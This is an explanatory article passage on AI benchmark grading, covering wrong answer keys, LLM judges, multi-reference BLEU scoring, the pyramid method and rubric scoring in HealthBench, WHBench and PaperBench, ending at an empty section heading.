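# Rubrics, multiple references and other alternatives to a single gold answer in AI evaluation

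## How a single reference answer limits a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks store a reference answer, also called a gold answer, that the test's makers believe is correct for each task. A response earns the point only if it agrees with the reference, and the score is the share of points earned. Marking exams from an answer key has the same problems. If the key is wrong, a pupil who answers correctly loses the mark, and a pupil who knows more than the person who wrote it can't show it.

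### How an item gets its mark

The simplest grader is a program, as in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the system under test submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or a symbolic expression. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing one earns zero.

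A program can grade by matching when an answer has one standard form. Sentences, and often formulas, can be written in more than one way, so many benchmarks use a judge, a language model that grades responses. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) write the usual arrangement in *Judging Against the Reference* as v = LLM(q, r, c), where the judge receives the question q, the reference answer r and the candidate's answer c, and returns a verdict v. "Correct" here means "agrees with r", although judges sometimes depart from r when it contradicts what they learned in training.

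In practice, comparing an answer with the reference takes several steps. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints the prompts used to audit Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-written questions across many fields. One prompt instructs the system to solve the problem and put its final answer in a box. Another is used to extract that answer from the surrounding working. The last gives a model the problem, the reference answer and the extracted answer, and instructs it to reply "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Uncertain". The model must accept equivalent mathematical forms and ignore formatting, but the prompt does not require it to solve the problem.

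That division of labour explains much of the method's appeal. Comparing two answers is usually far easier than finding one, so a cheap grader can mark questions that very few people could answer. Experts only have to write the key once. After that, anyone can test a new system for little more than the cost of running it, and different laboratories can compare their scores.

The alternatives loosen or drop the single reference. Multi-reference grading compares a response with several independently written reference answers. A rubric is a list or tree of criteria with points or weights, and the grader marks each criterion as met or not met. In reference-free judging, the judge sees the task and the response but no reference answer or task-specific rubric. Execution-based checking runs a program, such as a test suite or a proof checker, instead of reading the response. Some of these methods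 are already becoming more common in benchmarks. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of benchmark designs, reports that between 2024 and 2026 the share of benchmarks scored by language models rose by at least 10 percentage points and the share scored by execution rose by at least 6.9 points, even if 5% of each year's records did not belong in the count.

### Where the ceiling comes from

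The score ceiling is the highest score, or the highest level of ability, that a grading method can register. The definition covers both because a test can limit a flawless system to 94%, or give 100% to two systems when one is plainly better. These problems have four causes, and each needs a different fix.

A key error is a mistake in the reference, rubric or test that causes correct responses to be marked wrong. One physics question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the angles are between stars as seen by two observers. The reference answer was −√2, but the ratio can't be negative because a cosine never exceeds 1. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced the error to the last step of the arithmetic. The correct value is 2 − √2, which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had given.

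An unlisted answer is a valid response that the reference, rubric or test does not allow for, though the reference itself may be correct. A question in CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges, asks for the lowest energy of a model magnet without giving the formula for the energy. Physicists use two conventions for writing a spin, and its value in one is half its value in the other. The energy multiplies spins in pairs, so the two conventions give results that differ by a factor of four, as Ansari and colleagues' reviewer pointed out. If the answer key lists only one of these results, correct answers that use the other convention are marked wrong.

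A response that matches the reference gets full marks, so a better response can't score higher. Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, includes one where the task is to find the smallest possible value of a certain sum over all orderings of the numbers from 1 to n. The reference leaves the answer as another sum, of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n. GPT-5 reduced this to n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. Most people who needed the value would prefer GPT-5's version, but it can earn only the same single point as the reference version.

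Grader error is a wrong verdict by the judge or human grader when the reference or criterion is sound. PHYBench, another physics test, scores a formula by how many edits separate it from the reference formula. For the tension in a rope, GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference was √6·P/18. The program gave the answer zero, even though multiplying its top and bottom by √6 produces the reference.

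A better judge can reduce grading errors but can't fix errors in the answer key. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had two judges grade the same answers to a cleaned version of Omni-MATH: Omni-Judge, which came with the benchmark, and the newer GPT-5 mini. Mathematicians then examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about an answer by GPT-5. After setting aside faults in the dataset, they found Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4% of the remaining disagreements. Omni-Judge had also rejected the rounded-up formula above. The choice of judge affected the ranking too, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in first place only under GPT-5 mini. On the hardest quarter of the difficulty scale, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, almost 4 points higher.

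But in 14 of the 100 cases, the dataset was at fault. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists four pairs but omits (9, 2), even though 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 9² + 2² = 85. GPT-5 gave a general rule that covers the missing pair. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions to treat the reference as correct and marked the answer wrong. Omni-Judge, a much worse judge overall, marked it correct. So the more closely a judge follows its instructions, the more of the reference's mistakes end up in the score.

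### Six wrong keys in a hundred

Suppose a test has 100 one-point questions, and six of the reference answers are wrong. A system that answers every question correctly agrees with the key on 94 and scores 94%. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether the system got six questions wrong or the key contains six errors.

For systems that make mistakes of their own, write θ for the true accuracy, s for the chance that the grader marks a right answer right, and α for the chance that it marks a wrong answer right. The measured score r is then, on average,

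r = sθ + α(1 − θ).

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives this formula for human graders who sometimes err, and the same arithmetic covers wrong keys. To put numbers in, some assumptions are necessary:

- Each of the six wrong keys holds a definite wrong value, so a right answer to that question always loses the point.
- The grader makes no other mistakes.
- A system's errors fall evenly over the 100 questions, no more often on the six than elsewhere.
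- A system that errs on one of the six never happens to give the key's wrong value.

Under these assumptions s is 0.94, α is 0, and r = 0.94θ. A system that is truly 97% accurate scores 91.2% on average, and one that is truly 99% accurate scores 93.1%, so the real gap of 2 points shrinks to about 1.9. The effect is mild, since every score and every gap shrinks by 6% and the order stays the same. In general, if s and α are the same for all systems and s is larger than α, every gap is multiplied by s − α and the average ranking cannot change. The true accuracy is then θ = (r − α)/(s − α). On a single run of 100 questions, chance moves a score by more than the gap in this example.

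I would least trust the assumption that errors in the answer key are spread evenly. If the expert who wrote the key got a question wrong, the question is probably hard or invites a particular mistake, and systems may make the same mistake.

If the 97% system makes exactly three mistakes, and the 99% system makes exactly one, on a question where the answer key is correct, how their scores compare depends on how many of the 97% system's mistakes match errors in the key.

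| Mistakes the weaker system shares with the key | Score of the 97% system | Score of the 99% system | Score of a flawless system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 93 | 94 |
| 1 | 93 | 93 | 94 |
| 2 | 95 | 93 | 94 |
| 3 | 97 | 93 | 94 |

Two shared mistakes are enough to rank the worse system above the better one, and even above a flawless one. The correction formula cannot fix this ranking because α now differs between the systems. In the bottom row, α is 1 for the weaker system, which earns a point for every wrong answer, and 0 for the stronger one.

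A system can share a key's mistakes by independently making the same mistake as its author or by training on data that contains the key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that benchmark labels are frozen at release and that later benchmarks copy them, errors included. The study looks for bad labels by finding items where stronger models agree with the key less often than weaker ones. Of the items it flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the rest. Among reward models, which score other models' responses during training, one leading model agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, while its peers did so 38% of the time. That pattern is consistent with the model having seen the benchmark in training, or with its developers having tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

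Strong systems do not always copy the answer key, though. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) covers a task where a system picks the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. When experts changed the labels of 211 items, GPT-5.5 gained 190 points on those items and lost 5. A model that had memorised the old public labels would have lost points.

### How often the keys are wrong

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) repeated the group's original estimate that 7% of the benchmark's problems had errors, and used 10% to be cautious. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The second version of the benchmark, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

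Not all of these were wrong keys. Epoch AI's earlier estimate had also counted fatally ambiguous problems and faulty checking scripts. A wrong key can be hard to distinguish from a faulty problem statement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the statement of one public sample problem contained an error, and that several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as printed.

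The low estimate of errors affected what people believed about AI. In October 2025 Epoch AI counted the problems in the three lower tiers that any model had solved on any run, and got 57%. It guessed that unlimited reruns would raise this to less than 70%, attributed 10% to errors, and concluded that about 20% were probably too hard for the models of the day. The 2026 revision corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, leaving 57% unchanged. The two figures may agree by coincidence, since a model can sometimes match the answer key on a flawed problem. Still, some problems that seemed too hard for the models probably went unsolved because the answer key was wrong.

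Humanity's Last Exam is no better. Zhai and colleagues accepted 668 of its 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. The 1,143 revisions overstate the problem for scoring, because some changed only the worked explanation, which graders ignore. After correction, the accuracy of the models they tested rose by 30 to 40 points on items where the question or reference answer had been faulty, and by 7 to 10 points across the whole test. The top three models kept their order, but the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and third-placed GPT-5.2 narrowed from 7.1 points to 4.9. The simple formula predicts that correcting a key should widen gaps, so real key errors are evidently not spread evenly. The corrections are also somewhat circular, because the experts who made the final decisions worked with answers and proposed fixes from AI models.

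Ansari and colleagues had physicists review 250 questions from four physics benchmarks on which the grader had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. The reviewers attributed 143 of the rejections to errors in the problem or its reference answer, 95 to the grader, and 12 to the model. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam alone, they found 86 faulty items among 202 text-only questions.

These counts leave out any wrong key that GPT-5.6-Sol happened to match, because the reviewers looked only at questions it had failed. For the same reason, dropping the faulty questions favors GPT-5.6-Sol over its rivals. Fault was also hard to judge, and when two reviewers looked at the same case, they agreed 71% of the time, with a third settling the rest. The CritPt evidence avoids the selection problem because the experts checked every question in their subset, whatever the model had answered. GPT-5.6-Sol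 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 14.6 points on the original 70 challenges and by 32.9 points on the 54 that the experts kept. The two figures come from different question sets and different graders, so the change does not isolate the effect of key errors, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain why the lead more than doubled.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, contributed by experts. Each would typically take a world expert a day or less. The team avoided using judges for grading because a judge would introduce its own errors. Instead, they set values for the physical quantities in each problem so that the answer was a number rather than a formula, and a program could compare it with the key. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, got 49 of the 50 right.

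The initial grading marked Astra wrong on several more problems. When the team went back to the contributors, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answers to all of these problems proved right. On a test of 50 problems, each such error lowers a system's score by two points, which matters when the best systems are a few problems apart.

Chandra and colleagues also found that their key left out legitimate answers. After the final runs, they discovered that two problems did not fully specify their conventions, so they widened the key to accept the choices they had seen systems make. A later system that makes a different legitimate choice would still lose the point.

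The contributors to TheoPhysEval were specialists in their fields, and they found their mistakes because a machine's answer disagreed with theirs and somebody took the disagreement seriously. If the machine had made the same error, they would have had no such reason to look. Any replacement for the single reference answer also needs a source of knowledge, whether that is more experts, whoever writes the rubric, the judge or a program that runs the answer. Which of the four limits does each alternative remove, and where does it get the knowledge that the reference answer lacked?

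## Grading against several reference answers

The most direct way to add knowledge to an answer key is to collect answers from more people. Multi-reference grading comes from machine translation and summarisation, where researchers have long accepted that a task can have several right answers.

The grader then needs a rule for combining the references. It can compare the response with each reference separately and either keep the highest score, which is called best match, or average the scores. It can also pool the content of all the references and check how much of the response appears in the pool. The same response can get very different scores under these three rules.

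### How BLEU counts phrases

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 as a cheap substitute for human ratings of translations. BLEU measures how many of a translation's words and short phrases also occur in human reference translations, and it pools the references. Suppose a system produces "the committee put off the vote until next Monday", and two translators have written:

- A: "the committee postponed the vote until next Monday"
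- B: "the panel put off the vote to Monday"

The program lists every word in the system's translation and every run of two, three and four words, then looks for each in the references.

| Length of phrase | Phrases in the translation | Found in A | Found in B | Found in A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 words | 8 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 words | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 words | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
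| BLEU | | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

A phrase counts only as often as it occurs in the single reference that uses it most, so a system gains nothing by repeating "the". Dividing the matches in each row by the number of phrases gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄. With both references these are 9/9, 7/8, 5/7 and 3/6. The full formula, as given in *BLEUBERI* (2025), a study of BLEU as a training signal for language models, is

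BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ).

With the usual weights of 1/4, the second factor is the geometric mean of the four precisions, here 0.75. BP, the penalty for short translations, equals exp(1 − r/c) when the translation's length c is no greater than the length r of the closest reference, and 1 otherwise. Here the translation has nine words and the closest reference has eight, so there is no penalty. On a real test, the program adds up the counts over all the sentences before dividing.

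The system's translation is correct, but best match gives it 0.51 and averaging gives it 0.42. Pooling gives it 0.75 because it counts matches with both "committee" from A and "put off" from B. The translation still loses points because neither translator wrote "committee put". Combining references this way can be dangerous in other subjects. If one doctor recommends a drug at a low dose and another recommends a different drug at a high dose, a response that recommends the first drug at the high dose matches phrases from both.

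### How much a few references cover

Suppose that each reference covers a share c of the valid answers. A given valid answer then escapes one reference with probability 1 − c. If the authors choose independently, it escapes all k of them with probability (1 − c)ᵏ, so together they cover

1 − (1 − c)ᵏ.

With c = 0.3, two references cover 51% of the valid answers, four cover 76%, and it takes nine to pass 95%. If the writers all think alike, however, four references cover only the same 30% as one.

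Real authors fall between these cases. They have often read the same textbooks and trained in the same schools, which makes their answers more similar, but they also differ in habits and experience. Even when they write separately, their answers are not independent in the sense the formula needs, because some valid answers occur to almost everyone and others to almost no one. If half of the valid answers each have a 55% chance of appearing in any one reference, and the other half a 5% chance, the average is still 30%. But four references now cover 96% of the common half and 19% of the rare half, or 57% overall. Ten references cover only 70%, compared with the 97% the simple formula gives.

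Only unusual answers stay uncovered, so a system that approaches problems differently from the experts gains least from the extra references.

### Quantity against quality in translation

Translation researchers have tested this on data from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where many systems translate the same texts and people rate the results. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, used 22 systems that translated English news into German in 2019. They bought a second professional translation of the 1,997 sentences, then had other linguists paraphrase both translations as much as they could without changing the meaning. For each set of references, they compared BLEU's ranking of the systems with the human ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in the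 same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| References | τ |
|---|---|
| Original translation | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 0.76 |
| Both translations, pooled | 0.75 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 0.79 |
| Both translations and both paraphrases, pooled | 0.75 |
| Best-rated of the four for each sentence | 0.79 |

Twenty-two systems form 231 pairs, so a difference of 0.04 amounts to about five pairs. The gaps are small, but pooling two translations did no better than using the second alone, and pooling four references did worse than using one paraphrase.

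Freitag and colleagues blame translationese, the tendency of people translating from English to keep the English word order and choose the nearest equivalent words. Translators share this habit, so a second translation mostly favors the same wording as the first. Adding paraphrases to the references changed little, because most of the phrases they matched had already been matched by the ordinary translations. For the top-rated system, the sequence of four words or punctuation marks that most often matched the ordinary references was the German for ", he said.", with 28 matches. The most frequent matches with the paraphrases carried more meaning, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

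The shared habit could also reverse a ranking. Human raters compared three further systems and preferred the two that developers had modified to sound more natural over the plainest one. BLEU ranked the plainest system first, both with the original reference and with the better-rated of the two ordinary translations for each sentence. It matched the human ranking only when the paraphrases were the references, and even then only 0.2 points separated each system from the next.

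Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, found that using more references helped. They used English news translated into Czech, with four reference translations of rising quality: two from standard agencies, one from a high-quality agency and one from academics who study translation. They compared metrics with human ratings for each segment (roughly a sentence). Averaged over six metrics, the correlation (τ) was 0.129 with the worst reference, 0.154 with the high-quality agency's and 0.147 with the academics', which was the most expensive. The academics had restructured sentences to sound natural in Czech, which left fewer matches with the machines' more literal output.

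Averaging the scores from all four references raised τ to 0.166, and taking the best match gave 0.165. When Zouhar and Bojar drew references at random from a larger pool that included edited versions, the gains continued up to about seven references and then became negligible.

The two results are compatible. On one sentence, much of the score depends on whether the translator happened to pick the same words as the system, and extra references average out that luck. Over 1,997 sentences, the luck has mostly averaged out already. The remaining effect comes from what the translators have in common, and adding more translators of the same kind can't remove it. Test-makers who only want to reduce the luck can also add more sentences. Zouhar and Bojar cite an earlier finding that 3,000 sentences with one reference each are comparable to 100 or 200 sentences with six or seven.

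Extra references have also helped outside translation. *BLEUBERI* used language models to write reference answers to general chatbot instructions. BLEU agreed better with human preferences as the number of references grew, especially when stronger models wrote them.

### Whether human references still beat the systems

All of this assumes that the references are good enough to grade with. WMT's ratings can be used to check that, because its annotators rate the human reference as if it were another competing system. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected the results of the campaigns in which experts marked individual errors. In 2022 and 2023, the human reference came first in five of the six language pairs with usable data. In 2024, it came first in none of the three. It was second of 15 for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish, and two references for English to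 German came sixth and ninth of 19. Depending on the language pair, 19% to 87% of reference segments contained at least one marked error.

The 2025 evaluation covered more languages, and Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, reported that human references were in the winning group for only six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower.

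Human translators did better again in 2026. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed that year's ratings for 16 language pairs and found that human translation from scratch led all the systems. Post-editing, where a person corrects a machine's draft, came second with ratings averaged over documents but eighth with ratings averaged over segments. Only six of the 16 pairs had human entries, so the result is weak evidence about the other ten. It does suggest that how a person produces a reference matters as much as whether a person produced it.

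For 2026, WMT (2026) encouraged its translators to post-edit machine output and announced that many language pairs would have no human reference. It planned to use post-edited or machine-generated references for its companion competition between automatic metrics. References that begin as machine drafts are likely to resemble the output of the systems being graded, in which case the coverage formula overstates what they add.

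Kanojia and colleagues built machine-made references by having seven models translate each document under up to five sets of instructions. A program then chose one version using automatic quality scores. On segments that also had a human translation from scratch, human raters gave the machine-made references 78.0 points out of 100 and the human translation 83.7. Ranking 30 systems by character overlap still worked about equally well with either set, with a τ of 0.83 for the machine-made references and 0.82 for the human ones. So references can be worse than many of the systems they are used to grade and still produce a mostly correct ranking.

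The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which supplied 23% of the machine-made references. It overlapped with those references more than any other system did, but ranked only eighth in the human ratings.

### From references to weighted points

Word overlap is a crude way to compare answers, and it is worse for summaries because, as Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown explain in *The Pyramid Method*, summaries with different content can be equally good. The pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau first proposed in 2004, compares content instead of words. People split several reference summaries into content units, each a single piece of information, however it is worded. A unit's weight is the number of references that contain it.

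Take a made-up news story that four people have summarised. A system's summary contains three of the units from their summaries:

| Content unit | Weight | In the system's summary |
|---|---|---|
| A fire destroyed the factory | 4 | Yes |
| Nobody died | 3 | No |
| An electrical fault started the fire | 2 | Yes |
| 200 people lost their jobs | 2 | No |
| The factory made shoes | 1 | Yes |
| The mayor visited the site | 1 | No |

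The summary also reports that the owners had ignored two safety warnings. This is in the story, but none of the four people mentioned it, so its weight is zero. The total is 4 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7. The best possible total for a summary with four units is 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11, so the score is 7/11, or 64%.

Summaries that select different facts can earn full marks. A three-unit summary with the fire, the absence of deaths and the electrical fault scores 9 out of 9, and so does one with the job losses in place of the fault. The second summary would have lost marks against a single reference that mentioned the fault but not the job losses.

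The table is a rubric. "States that nobody died" is an answer-bearing criterion, meaning it contains part of the answer, and it is worth three points. The people who wrote the references didn't have to choose the criteria or their weights. The criteria came from splitting the references into units, and the weights came from counting how many references contained each unit. Someone still has to decide where one unit ends and the next begins, and whether a response expresses each unit.

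A drawback of weighting by popularity is that the ignored warnings may be the most important fact in the story, yet the summary gets no points for including them. They even lower its score, because they count as one of its four units. Without them it would have earned 7 out of 9, or 78%. If one of the four writers had mentioned the warnings, they would have been worth one point, as much as the mayor's visit. The method measures what the writers agree on, which is often what matters most, but it gives no extra weight to an expert who sees something important that the others miss.

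### Several clinicians per question

*WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) combines independent reference answers with a separately written rubric. The benchmark tests 22 language models on 47 questions about women's health, including fertility treatment, contraception and cancer screening. Four to six clinicians (4.5 on average) answered each question without seeing one another's answers. The panel included gynaecologists, fertility nurses, cancer specialists and orthopaedic surgeons with general medical training. This mix should make the answers more varied than those of five gynaecologists from one hospital, although some members will know less about a given question than others.

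The judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, received all the expert answers for a question, a checklist written for that question and the kind of mistake the question was meant to expose. It then marked the response on 23 criteria that were the same for every question. For example, a right central conclusion earned 6 points and a wrong one lost 3. A program added up the points, which could range from −58 to 92, and converted the total to a percentage with (total + 58)/150 × 100. The expert answers therefore affected the score through the judge's verdicts on the criteria, rather than through a best match or average over the answers.

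This arrangement can handle disagreement between experts more sensibly than phrase counting, since the judge can recognise two defensible treatments as alternatives, but it doesn't show how the judge settles such cases. Because every response was graded using both the references and the rubric, the results can't show how much the second, third or fourth expert answer contributed.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 72.1%. Maurya and colleagues graded only the models, but the experts would probably have fallen well short of full marks. The experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically wrote 200 to 500, and a 94-word answer could hardly satisfy all the criteria on follow-up care, conflicting evidence, cited guidelines and social circumstances. The model's score therefore does not place it at 72% of an expert's level. Full marks in WHBench represent what the rubric's writers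 wanted in an answer, whether or not any clinician on the panel wrote one like it.

### What the extra authors change

Errors in the answer key do much less harm when each question has several references whose authors err independently. In the earlier test, six keys in a hundred were wrong. If each question instead has four references that are each wrong 6% of the time, a right answer loses the point under best match only when all four are wrong, which happens about once in 77,000 questions. But 22% of the questions now have at least one wrong reference, and a system that makes the same mistake earns an undeserved point. Requiring a response to match at least two references would prevent most of that, though it would also reject valid answers that only one author thought of. The authors' errors may also not be independent, since a question that invites a particular mistake can lead several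 of them to make it.

Having a second person write a reference also helps before grading starts, because a disagreement between the two references is a reason to check both. In TheoPhysEval, the physicists had no such reason to check their answers until a machine produced a different one. Comparing references also makes it easy to find some errors that are otherwise hard to find. For example, two independent translators would rarely write the same wrong name, but when Kim and colleagues replaced names in reference translations with other names, none of the eight translation metrics they tested reliably detected the change. The swaps changed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs among nine systems.

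Using several reference answers makes it less likely that a correct answer is missing from the list, roughly to the extent that the people writing the references differ from one another. The grader can still make mistakes. In WHBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 served as a second judge, labelling responses "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect", and its labels matched the first judge's only 51.6% of the time. The two judges' rankings of the models were much closer, with a correlation of 0.916.

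Using several references can slightly raise the standard for full marks. When Freitag and colleagues took the best-rated of their four references for each sentence, human raters gave the combined set 95.3 out of 100, compared with 86.7 for the best single reference. To earn full marks, a response must then match the best reference for each question, which may be a higher standard than any one author could maintain throughout. A response that is better than every reference earns no extra credit, and under phrase matching it may even lose points for wording found in none of them.

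## How a rubric turns a response into a score

For most rubrics, an expert decides what a good response should contain and how many points each item is worth. The pyramid method instead builds its rubric by counting what reference answers contain.

### Criteria and points

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they took too much paracetamol yesterday, feel fine and want to know what to do. A small made-up rubric for the reply could look like this, with verdicts on two responses:

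| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to contact a doctor or poison centre today, even without symptoms | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Asks how much they took and over what period | +7 | Not met | Met |
| Uses words that someone without medical training would understand | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Advises the person to make themselves vomit | −8 | Met | Not met |

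A response meets a criterion by doing what the criterion describes. One criterion describes a mistake, advising the person to vomit, so a response that meets it loses eight points.

Three of these criteria are answer-bearing, because someone who knew nothing about overdoses could learn from them to call a poison centre, ask about the dose and not induce vomiting. The one about plain words is a property criterion, meaning it names a quality that any good answer should have, including an answer to a question about back pain.

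Some criteria name a topic but not what a response should say about it. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of Chinese medical cases, describes a 62-year-old man with high blood pressure who woke with chest pain and sweating. Guidelines call for a heart tracing and a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage. The matching criterion, as summarized in the paper, requires only a "substantive clinical workup". A judge applying this criterion has to rely on its own knowledge of which tests belong in the workup.

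The criteria above allow only "met" or "not met". *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes grading software that also accepts ordered levels, such as a scale from 1 to 5, and unordered categories. The rubrics in the rest of this section all use yes-or-no criteria, so a response that barely meets a criterion gets the same points as one that meets it very well.

### HealthBench: adding and subtracting points

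HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, applies rubrics of this kind to 5,000 conversations about health. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a separate implementation of the test, 262 physicians in 60 countries wrote the 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the median conversation has 11 criteria. About 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy. Another 16% cover awareness of context, such as noticing that the user has left out something important, and the rest cover communication and following instructions.

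The judge receives the conversation, the response and one criterion, decides whether the response meets it, and then repeats this for the next criterion. OpenAI used its own GPT-4.1 as the judge, which agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, according to Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. A program then calculates

score = (points of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points).

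Response A meets the criteria worth +10, +5 and −8, for a total of 7 points. The positive criteria add up to 10 + 7 + 5 = 22 points, so its score is 7/22, or 32%. Without the advice to vomit, it would have scored 15/22, or 68%.

The denominator doesn't include penalties, so a mistake lowers the score more when the physicians' positive criteria add up to fewer points. Here the advice to vomit lowers the score by 36 percentage points. If the positive criteria had been worth 80 points in total, the same advice would have lowered it by 10.

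A response can also score below zero. One that only advises vomiting gets −8/22, or −36%. HealthBench keeps negative scores for individual conversations and limits only the final average to between 0 and 100%. Autorubric uses the same fraction but raises each negative score to zero before averaging. The difference matters most for systems that usually respond well but occasionally give dangerous advice. If a system scores 100% on one conversation and −36% on another, its average is 32% under HealthBench's rule and 50% under Autorubric's.

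If a rubric contains only penalties, the denominator is zero, so Rao and Callison-Burch's software starts at 100% and subtracts. The judge can also mark a criterion as impossible to assess. By default in their experiments, the software dropped that criterion from the calculation. If the judge could not tell whether response A asked about the dose, dropping the criterion would remove seven points from the denominator and raise the score to 7/15, or 47%, whereas counting it as unmet would leave the score at 7/22, or 32%.

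A total of zero points becomes 39% in WHBench, the women's health test, because totals there can go as low as −58. In HealthBench, it stays at 0%. Neither scale is wrong, but a reader can't compare percentages from the two tests.

A response earns full marks only if it meets every positive criterion and avoids every negative one. In an illustrative example from Inspect Evals, a woman with diabetes is about to start insulin and fears needles and low blood sugar. The response explains why doctors prescribe insulin, lists warning signs of low blood sugar, mentions that modern pens have very fine needles and leaves the dose to her doctor. It earns all 22 points. A reply that also asked what frightened her about needles might help her more, but it could not score higher.

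One part of HealthBench reuses just 34 criteria, on which physicians had reached a consensus, across 3,671 conversations. So few criteria can hardly contain the answers to thousands of different questions, and most of them describe properties of a response. Borgohain and Mariathas split the criteria into 74 smaller requirements and had three language models classify each one. By majority vote, 70% were normative, meaning that they call for a judgement about what a good response should do rather than a check of a fact or procedure. This figure is rough, since the individual models classified between 71% and 91% of the requirements as normative.

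### PaperBench: a tree instead of a list

A list of 11 criteria suits a reply of a few paragraphs, but some tasks produce much larger work. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents, which are models that can run commands and edit files, can replicate the experiments in 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference. The agents must work from scratch and cannot use the authors' code or see the rubrics.

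Each rubric is a tree. The top node is the statement that the submission has replicated the paper's main contributions. The branches divide this into separate findings, then into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these smallest requirements, called leaves, and each leaf is graded pass or fail.

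The leaves come in three types:

- Code development: the submission contains what looks like correct code for some part of the work.
- Execution: that part actually ran.
- Result match: the output supports a particular finding in the paper.

Before grading, Starace and colleagues copy the submission to a new virtual machine and run the agent's script for reproducing its results. This separates results that the code can generate from numbers that the agent merely wrote into a file. For a result-match leaf, the judge receives the script, its log and the files produced in the new run, but not the rest of the source code. A submission without a script fails every execution and result-match leaf. Scripts could run for up to 12 hours, but the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average.

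The code and execution leaves give partial credit. In principle, result-match leaves would be enough, because a submission that matches all the results has replicated the paper. But with those leaves alone, an agent that wrote most of the code and made one fatal mistake would score the same as an agent that wrote nothing. There are 3,674 leaves for code, 4,076 for execution and 566 for results.

The score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. Take a made-up paper that reports that a new training method makes fewer errors than the standard one. An agent writes all the code and runs it, but the new method does no better:

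- Whole paper: (1 × 100% + 3 × 50%) / 4 = 62.5%
  - Methods, weight 1: (2 × 100% + 1 × 100%) / 3 = 100%
    - Code for the new method (code development), weight 2: pass
    - Code for the standard method (code development), weight 1: pass
  - Comparison, weight 3: (1 × 100% + 1 × 100% + 2 × 0%) / 4 = 50%
    - Code that measures the errors of both methods (code development), weight 1: pass
    - Both methods ran, and the log records their errors (execution), weight 1: pass
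    - The new method made fewer errors (result match), weight 2: fail

A leaf's share of the final score is the product of its shares at each level. The missing result accounts for 3/4 × 2/4, or 37.5%, of the total. The code for the standard method accounts for 1/4 × 1/3, or about 8%.

PaperBench's headline score is the average over 20 equally weighted papers, so a leaf in a short rubric counts for more than one in a long rubric. One paper's rubric has 1,963 leaves and another's has 69, so an average leaf in the shorter rubric counts 28 times as much as one in the longer rubric.

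### The labour behind a rubric

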